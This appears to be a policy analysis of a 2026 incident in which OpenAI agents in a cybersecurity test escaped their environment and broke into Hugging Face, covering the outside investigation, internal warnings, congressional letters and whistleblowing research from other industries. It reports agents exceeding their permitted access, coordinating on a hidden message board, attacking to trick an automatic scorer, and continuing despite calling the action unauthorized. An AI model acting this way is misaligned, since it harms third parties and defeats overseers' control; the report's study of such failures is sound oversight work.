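Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian that the people who examined the break-in did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they contrasted this with plane crashes, where government investigators have the legal power to compel evidence and preserve records. They want a federal body with similar powers over serious AI incidents. It could work with experts such as METR.

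Their objection doesn't depend on anyone at METR being dishonest, because a company that can choose the questions can leave out those it least wants to answer. OpenAI had a reason for its choice of dates, since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. But the choice also kept outsiders from examining the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which a regulator might care about just as much.

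The need for access probably threatens METR's independence more than the need for money does. METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could afford to offend a customer, but losing access would hurt it more. A reader commented on the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

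The investigators wrote that they were aware their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood's website, Greenblatt (2026) called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

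This kind of pressure is more likely to lead assessors to omit or soften findings than to make false statements. Policymakers should therefore give a lot of weight to an invited assessor's findings when they embarrass the host, and much less to the absence of criticism, especially on subjects the agreement excluded. For example, OpenAI could not fairly cite the METR investigation as evidence that its safeguards were sound, because the investigators had agreed not to assess them.

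The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of their analysis. There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and three people could not read them all in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

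They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those errors. OpenAI's schedule therefore affected the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. A team with three months could have read far more of the transcripts itself.

### What access does a proper inquiry need?

METR published its proposal for investigating misbehaviour by AI agents on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The table compares the access METR asked for in the proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what OpenAI provided.

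| Access METR wants | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
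| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The last two rows matter most for preventing a repeat. Transcripts can show what agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but to find out why a model was inclined to act that way, investigators need to look at how the lab trained it. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI is best understood as that first, narrow stage, though nobody has announced a second.

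Anthropic later offered METR broader terms for investigating the four incidents in which its models had got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

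This arrangement was useful before METR had published anything, because preparing for an outsider's questions can lead a company to check its own work. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, its staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they came across a set that the search had missed, and they found the fourth incident there.

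### Inside Anthropic with a badge

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

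Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works at Anthropic's desks on Anthropic's computers is arguably not fully independent operationally, though it is hard to see how else it could see what an employee sees.

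The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which staff surveys had failed to measure reliably. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other developers.

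Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since anything that shows how a lab speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But because the evidence is hidden, nobody outside can redo the October assessment. The testers who had ten days with Opus 5.5 knew much less than the team in Anthropic's offices, but another laboratory could check their results by giving a similar model similar tasks. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have disagreed.

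Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had warned about this in September, before METR's October assessment. Writing in a personal capacity, she argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science did not yet support talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" labs' safety. Accountants can audit a company's books because they have agreed rules for what the books should contain, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra doubted that the field could develop safety standards if everyone had to rely on opaque judgement.

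METR secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A legislator who wants to know what Anthropic is withholding can start with that table.

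## Who knew what before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few events inside a frontier lab have left so many public records, which include a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, press reports based on internal emails, and a series of letters from Congress. Together, these records show which insiders had noticed something wrong before the attack and, in some cases, whom they told.

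### What people learned, and when

Most of the dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's report.

- Months before the attack: Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring tests of its newest models properly. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast.
- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
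- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Security staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- 5 July: Another alert followed, after agents had overloaded an internal server. Staff found that the agents had taken control of it, and shut it down. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- 11–13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice.
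- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19–20 July: A further alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and within a day it had evidence that its agents were the intruder.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its report, and so did METR and Redwood.
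- 31 August: OpenAI replied to questions from Congress.
- September: An outside researcher found activity from 13 May that OpenAI's report had not fully described.
- 29 September: The New York Times revealed the employees' emails.
- 29 October: Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI about those emails.

### Staff who saw the early signs

The message board began on 12 May, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving notes for one another on a server that stored software packages. OpenAI describes the people who noticed this later that month only as "an internal team", so it isn't clear whether they were safety staff, model researchers or someone else.

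The staff who handled the alert on 27 June also learned about the board. They worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. By 5 July, at least two groups of employees had seen the board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response that day did not know about it or what the messages between agents meant.

The repairs after 5 July wiped the agents' message board, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Leaders who didn't know about the board had little reason to check whether the agents would build another. By 8 July the agents had built one, and they used it to coordinate the attack.

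The researchers running the test may have known even less. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring systems failed to alert these researchers. Without an alert, they would have had to find out from the agents' logs, which contained plenty of evidence. In one log, an agent attacking Hugging Face wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" and kept reasoning about how to reach its goal.

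So the people with the most authority over the response did not know something that more junior colleagues had known for days or weeks. This could have happened without any of these employees hiding anything, because each group may have thought its problem was small and self-contained.

### What the executives knew

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprinted the start of the New York Times story, the reporters read messages in which the two employees worried about how the company monitored its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time.

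The executives answered the employees but put the schedule first, so "ignored" is not quite right. The employees told the Times that OpenAI introduced no new security protocols afterwards. This claim relies on their account, and they might not have heard about every new measure, but the company's records could settle it.

The employees were judging adequacy, and their judgement has held up better than most. OpenAI states in its report that the guardrails it already used on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The company had left them off during the test to measure everything the models could do.

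The executives' reply did not necessarily lead to the break-in. They were talking about models due for release, while OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, played a smaller part. On 27 June, a monitoring tool did raise an alert, and staff found the cause. More alerts would have helped only if someone had been willing to stop a test because of them.

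If the employees sent the emails in April, they were giving a general warning about weak monitoring. If they sent them at the end of May, they may already have heard about the message board, and the executives would have had a more specific reason to act.

It is also unclear which executives knew. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports that OpenAI employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the day-to-day security decisions and that Sam Altman is not deeply involved. If the employees are right, Altman might be able to tell a committee truthfully that he never saw the emails, but that would not show whether Brockman or Stuckey had seen them.

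OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. That doesn't really answer the complaint, because the two employees had already reached top executives without getting the change they wanted.

### What OpenAI told the public and Congress

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the signs from May and June. It said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which set off the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also detected the attack on Hugging Face on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

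Daniel Kokotajlo correctly told the New York City Council that OpenAI took "days" to find out. Nine days passed between the first break-in on 11 July and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. In its defence, OpenAI published the statement only a day later and described its findings as preliminary.

The August report was much more candid. Almost everything the public knows about the internal team in May and the decision on 27 June comes from OpenAI. The company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Admissions like this deserve considerable weight because they gave state investigators and potential plaintiffs something to use against the company. But OpenAI could still have left out other embarrassing facts.

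On 10 August, seven weeks before the Times published its story, Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked in a letter released by his office whether OpenAI had monitored the agents during the attack. He also asked about reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, pointing to publications including its own and those of the outside investigators. Two days later Casar (2026) wrote back that this was insufficient, complaining that OpenAI had not said how often its models had got onto the internet without permission, or how it had classified them under its Preparedness Framework. He also raised reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which he said OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document.

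He presumably didn't know about the employees' emails then. After the Times revealed them, he led a third letter, addressed to Altman and dated 29 October. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the 20 Democrats noted that the company's August reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings. They also objected to OpenAI's firing of three researchers, which Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) connects to the Hugging Face investigation. They asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

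The people who drafted the August reply may have left out the emails because they had never heard of them. Knowledge of the message board had also failed to spread within the company. Or they may have known about the emails but thought that Casar's questions didn't cover them, or left them out because they were embarrassing. If Casar had asked whether any employee had warned executives in writing about weak monitoring, OpenAI could not have given a complete answer without mentioning the emails.

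### What outsiders found

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but it didn't know who was responsible. It had worked out that the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It couldn't tell which model was behind the attack. OpenAI knew that its models had misbehaved in its own systems but didn't know that they had attacked anyone else.

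On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had enough evidence to be confident about what had happened until they compared their findings.

METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, whereas OpenAI had first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain them. According to Forlini's August article, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, partly matches this account. The investigators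 also counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Casar pointed out in his September letter that none of them had alerted a human.

OpenAI's report mentions that on 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent used someone else's exposed login to look for a file on Hugging Face. It also describes further activity there on 26 May, and says there is no evidence connecting this with the July break-in. The outside researcher's finding in September showed that the report's account of the 13 May incident was incomplete. METR and Redwood could not have supplied the missing details, because the agreed period began six weeks after the incident.

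Journalists contributed the emails, and one journalist, Forlini, noted that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt, meaning the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Without it, outsiders can't judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents to go to extremes.

The published account of this attack doesn't mention data workers or other contractors, but they can matter in similar cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a contractor called Irregular mistakenly allowed models onto the internet during tests for Meta and Anthropic, and that those models then broke into real companies. An investigator who interviewed only lab employees about those incidents would miss the people who set up the tests.

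| Group | What it knew, and when | Whom it told | What was later confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees | Months before: monitoring of tests was weak | Executives, and later the New York Times | The Times read the messages; OpenAI says its usual guardrails would have detected the attack |
| Executives | Months before: the employees' warning | The employees, that tests had to move fast | The Times reported the exchange; which executives knew is unclear |
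| An internal team | Late May: the message board and forbidden internet access | Unclear | OpenAI confirmed both in August |
| On-call security staff | 27 June: agents were using the board and moving through the network | Unclear, but they advised that the test could continue | OpenAI confirmed the alert and the advice |
| Leaders of the 5 July response | 5 July: agents had taken over a server | The maker of the server's software, on 6 July | OpenAI says they didn't know about the board |
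| Researchers running the test | Apparently nothing about the attack until OpenAI investigated | Not applicable | Forlini's reading of the report supports this |
| Hugging Face | By 16 July: AI agents had broken in, model unknown | The public | OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 21 July |
| METR and Redwood | August: how the agents cooperated and why they attacked | The public, with some redactions | OpenAI's summary partly agrees on the motive |
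| An outside researcher | September: further activity from 13 May | The public | OpenAI's report had described part of it |

The most important gap is in the row for the internal team, because an outsider can't tell whether the team told anyone. If it told nobody, OpenAI needs to make it easier for staff to report odd behaviour. If it told a manager who did nothing, the problem is how managers respond to such reports.

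### How obvious was the danger at the time?

Readers of the timeline already know how it ends, which makes the entries for May and June look more alarming. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. A timeline makes the bias worse by leaving out the other events of those weeks, including odd ones that led to nothing.

Some of what the staff saw was probably ambiguous. OpenAI lets some agents communicate with each other and gives some of them internet access, so neither was strange in itself. Models in a cybersecurity test are also supposed to look for weaknesses, so a tool that detects network probing may well go off when the test is going to plan. The on-call staff on 27 June could have thought the model was doing its assigned task a little too aggressively.

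At OpenAI too, some staff had raised concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Executives therefore had more than three years to deal with the problem, which counts against them. But they had also heard such warnings many times without a disaster like this one following, and may have learned to discount them.

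Hindsight can also make a company's new safeguards look better than they are. On 29 October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but OpenAI knew what it was looking for. In August, the company said it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitors in the October replay had similar help, the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. The replay would be more persuasive if OpenAI also published how often the same monitors raise false alarms in an ordinary week.

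A fairer way to judge the decision on 27 June would be to show experienced security engineers the alert, mixed in with several dozen others from the same month, and ask which alerts justified stopping a test. The engineers would have to see only what the on-call staff saw, and since most of them will have heard about Hugging Face by now, someone would need to disguise the details. If nearly all the engineers would have stopped the test, the decision was poor. If they would have let it run and stopped ten harmless tests instead, the on-call staff were mostly unlucky.

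Still, a decision can be wrong even when disaster is unlikely. Suppose pausing a test for a day costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $50 million. If a pause would prevent a break-in, it is worth the money when the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but they show that the on-call staff didn't need to predict the attack on Hugging Face to justify a pause. They knew that agents were exchanging messages through a server meant for something else and using it to move through the network. It is hard to believe that the chance of serious harm looked smaller than 1 in 500 at the time.

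OpenAI seems to have accepted something like this argument. The Next Web (2026) reports that its responders now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The alert on 27 June was genuine and the staff knew it, so this rule would have required them to pause the test.

Hindsight is less of an excuse for the executives who answered the emails, because the two employees were asking for better monitoring of tests, not a prediction of a particular attack. That monitoring would have been useful against many possible failures, most of which never happened. Whether the delay was worth it depends on how long the monitoring would have taken to set up, and neither side has published an estimate.

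Witnesses can suffer from hindsight bias too. An employee who felt vaguely uneasy during a conversation in May may sincerely remember in October having predicted a break-in, and a manager may remember the same conversation as routine. The two employees' emails are valuable because they show what the employees thought before anyone knew the outcome. No such record from the internal team is public. In August, OpenAI wrote its description of what the team saw, and its use of the word "disallowed" for the internet access may reflect what the company knew by then.

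The team's messages from May would show how worried its members were, and they may still become public. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

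## What does research in other industries show about insider reports?

The Hugging Face break-in is a single case, so it can't show how often staff notice problems or how often they are right. Researchers in finance, medicine and aerospace have had far more evidence to study. Some of their results apply quite directly to AI companies, while others depend on features of fraud or rockets that AI doesn't share.

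### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In their 2009 paper *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to find out who first revealed each major fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004. The Journal of Finance published it in 2010.

The three economists started with 2,171 lawsuits by shareholders and kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed weak or irrelevant suits, such as those that a judge had dismissed or the company had settled for less than $3 million, which left 216. For each case they searched the news, usually finding about 800 articles, and worked out who had started the chain of events.

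Dyck and colleagues credit whoever set a scandal in motion, not those who added details later, so their choice is not always the famous whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
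|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but only about one in six. Auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, who have a duty to look for fraud, together exposed 26, the same number as employees. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some journalists and short sellers may have had secret tips from employees. The figure for short sellers is also uncertain, because most of it was inferred from unusual trading before the news broke.

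*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, while internal audit, the next most common method, found 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they helped to uncover roughly a quarter of all the cases. Customers supplied 21% and vendors 11%.

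The main reason for the difference is probably who the victim was. Most people in the ACFE cases stole from their employer, so the managers who received a tip usually wanted to hear it. In the shareholder lawsuits, the managers were accused of deceiving investors. Complaints about AI companies are usually more like the lawsuits. A tester who thinks a release was rushed is criticising the people who approved it, and they may also be the people she is supposed to tell. Even in the ACFE data, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

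No single group exposes most frauds, according to research, and the Hugging Face break-in fits that pattern. A government that listened only to OpenAI's employees would have missed a lot about the break-in.

AI has fewer of the other groups that exposed frauds, though. Industry regulators exposed 13% of the frauds, often during ordinary inspections, but few governments inspect AI labs. Anthropic's share sale gave short sellers and analysts a reason to investigate that company, and they already had one to investigate Google and Meta. But they will look for facts that move the share price, which a safety problem might not do.

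### Do managers and staff see the same risks?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that people at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At odds of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

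The record of earlier rockets supported the engineers. A range safety officer studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that with great care NASA might get below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

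An inquiry into a disaster tends to make the optimists look foolish, so the shuttle's later record is a fairer test of the estimates. The shuttle flew 110 more times after the Challenger disaster, and NASA lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 110 flights was about two in three. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was about 1 in 900. NASA had also redesigned the boosters before these flights, which should have brought the risk closer to the managers' figure.

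Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail, and rank alone did not explain why people disagreed.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

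The manufacturer's engineers thought the engines were about 33 times safer than NASA's engineers did, so the answer an inquiry got would have depended heavily on whose engineers it asked. The comparison comes from a small number of interviews, some of them informal, so it can't show how much the employer matters in general. But it suggests that a committee questioning a lab's technical staff should ask whether a witness built the safeguard she is praising.

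Feynman also checked NASA's judgement of what was adequate by comparing its standards with its earlier ones, which meant he didn't have to decide what was adequate himself. At first, two sample main engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to certify. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the time limit for the blades at that same point and began to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, so that by its definition no engine had ever failed.

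This method also works well for AI. Labs often rewrite their safety frameworks, and an outsider who doesn't know how many tests are enough can still ask which thresholds a company has loosened and what it had learned that justified the change. Some changes will have good reasons. Anyone looking for this pattern should also look at changes that made the rules stricter.

Feynman's argument about near misses also applies to AI. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. The damage was only a third as deep as the damage that had made a seal fail in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that nobody fully understood them. OpenAI's on-call staff had a comparable warning on 27 June, when they learned of the agents' message board. It had done no serious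 harm by then, but nobody had designed the test to work that way.

### What hospital surveys add

Singer, Falwell and colleagues (2008) had much better data on rank than Feynman did. For *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals*, they surveyed a random sample of staff at 92 American hospitals between March 2004 and May 2005, and 18,361 people replied. They counted how often people gave a "problematic" answer, one that suggested a poor attitude to safety at the hospital.

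Senior managers gave such answers 12.4% of the time and frontline staff 17.6%, according to *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Singer and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.8 percentage points, with supervisors in between. The disagreement at NASA was much larger, with estimates differing by a factor of a thousand.

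Managers and frontline staff reported similar observations but judged their hospital differently. About 30% of respondents said they had come across unsafe care, and that share varied little with rank. But about 34% of frontline staff mentioned a fear of blame or punishment for mistakes, compared with 19% of senior managers. If the same is true at AI labs, a committee can learn a lot by asking an executive what she saw before asking whether the safeguards are good enough.

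The gap also depended on profession. Nurses who had become senior managers gave problematic answers 11.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for frontline nurses. Among doctors the figures were 16.1% and 17.0%, so rank made almost no difference. The researchers suggest the reason may be that most doctors keep treating patients after they become managers, while nurses usually stop. If that guess is right, an AI executive who still reads some of the raw transcripts might have a view closer to the testers' than one who sees only the summary.

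Managers are often more optimistic about safety than their staff, but other hospital studies show exceptions. In *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, managers gave slightly fewer problematic answers than other groups overall, but they gave more than doctors or nurses on questions about psychological safety (broadly, whether people feel able to speak up). Nelson, Stone and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Safety Climate*, compared two groups at 149 hospitals in California. Infection-control specialists rated senior managers' engagement with safety slightly higher than quality directors did, though the directors were presumably closer to senior management.

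### Boeing and the missing reports

Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. During the year-long review, an expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and the results of seven staff surveys, and held more than 250 interviews with people at Boeing and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. In the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024), the panel reported a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and the rest of the company.

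The panel relied mainly on interviews and gave no figures by rank, so nobody can compare the gap with the one in hospitals. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel's account is more useful for explaining how such a gap can last. Boeing had an online system called Speak Up for reporting concerns, but employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. A director who looked only at the official reports could therefore have sincerely believed the factory was in much better shape than it was. The same could easily happen at a lab where testers mention odd behaviour to a colleague or a manager and nobody records it.

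Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at AI developers are more worried than junior staff doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from NASA, where managers were the less worried group. Marks was talking about whether AI could cause human extinction, while NASA's managers were talking about whether their own machine was safe. A chief executive could be very afraid of AI in general and still overrate her own company's tests. Nobody has published a survey that would settle whether senior staff at AI developers trust their own safeguards more than junior staff do. A lab could run one like the hospitals' in a few weeks, asking every rank the same questions about the same safeguards.

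### How often are internal reports right?

Studies that begin with exposed frauds can't show how often accusations are false. Company hotline records are better for that. In *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, Welch and Stubben (2020) describe their research on more than 2 million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for handling reports, so it benefits from findings that these products are worthwhile.

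Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements and fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) found that when a company's use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average), it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements.

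This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Welch and Stubben also found that companies with more reports were more profitable and better governed, and a well-run company might have both few lawsuits and staff who trust it enough to report problems. Still, serious trouble at a company ought to produce more reports and more lawsuits, yet companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. Managers who hear about a problem early have a chance to fix it before anyone sues.

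A lab with few internal safety reports isn't necessarily safer than one with many. If a regulator treated a high number as a bad sign, managers would have a reason to discourage reporting. Welch and Stubben mention that some managers have done this by changing the hotline's phone number.

Reports to outsiders have the opposite association. Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal found that companies faced more lawsuits and performed worse after whistleblowers exposed them publicly, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*. Their sample combined complaints to a US government agency with press reports of financial fraud. Dyck and colleagues caution that these complaints probably included more frivolous claims than lawsuits do, because no court had screened them.

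Publicity alone can lead to lawsuits, so the exposed companies may not have been worse than others whose problems stayed secret. But many people who go public have tried an internal route first, as the two OpenAI employees did. By the time the public hears from them, management has often had a chance to fix the problem and hasn't done so, which would help explain why external reports are a worse sign than internal ones.

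Rewards might also affect the accuracy of reports. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are often available, and 14% elsewhere. They worried that the money might also encourage false accusations, but found that the share of weak shareholder lawsuits was lower in health care than in other industries. This is only partly reassuring, because they counted shareholder lawsuits rather than employees' claims under the Act.

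### Is hearsay better than it sounds?

A company substantiates a report when its investigators conclude that the allegation was at least partly true. In the NAVEX data, companies substantiated secondhand reports, from people who had heard about a problem without seeing it, more often than firsthand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) found that they did so nearly twice as often. An earlier analysis found almost 50% more often, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

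Stubben and Welch (2019), in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, accept that firsthand information about any given event is presumably more accurate than secondhand information. But firsthand and secondhand reporters report different things. Someone using a hotline to report a firsthand problem may be complaining about a broken thermostat, while someone with secondhand information is more likely to suspect a colleague of embezzlement.

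An invented example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose a company receives 100 reports of each type.

| | Petty complaints substantiated | Serious complaints substantiated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firsthand | 16 of 80 (20%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 30 of 100 |
| Secondhand | 2 of 20 (10%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 50 of 100 |

Firsthand reports are more reliable on both serious and less serious matters, but secondhand reports are more reliable overall because more of them concern serious matters. A committee choosing between two accounts of the same test at an AI lab should still prefer the one from someone who was there.

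The figures also measure which reports companies accept, and companies can misjudge them. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues ran experiments to find out why managers trust secondhand reports. According to the Harvard Business Review summary, managers think people who pass on a concern are trying to help and have already checked it. Those managers may be too trusting. They may also be too sceptical of accusations against themselves, which would make the acceptance rate a poor guide to the accuracy of complaints about a lab's leaders.

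Anonymous reports could have a lower substantiation rate even if the people who make them lie no more often than those who give their names. In the NAVEX data, 71.5% of people gave their names, so investigators could go back to them with questions. If an anonymous report leaves out the date of a meeting, investigators may fail to substantiate a true allegation because they have nobody to ask.

Even a vague report can be worth pursuing. Welch and Stubben found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees write very little at first because they want to see who will talk to them, and tell the rest in person. This is some defence of Jacob Coxon, whom reporters criticised for announcing his resignation without evidence. But a hotline report starts a private conversation with someone who can investigate,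 and a post on X usually doesn't. The value of a vague warning depends on somebody asking follow-up questions, as the New York City Council tried to do.

### Why fraud is easier to prove than a bad safety decision

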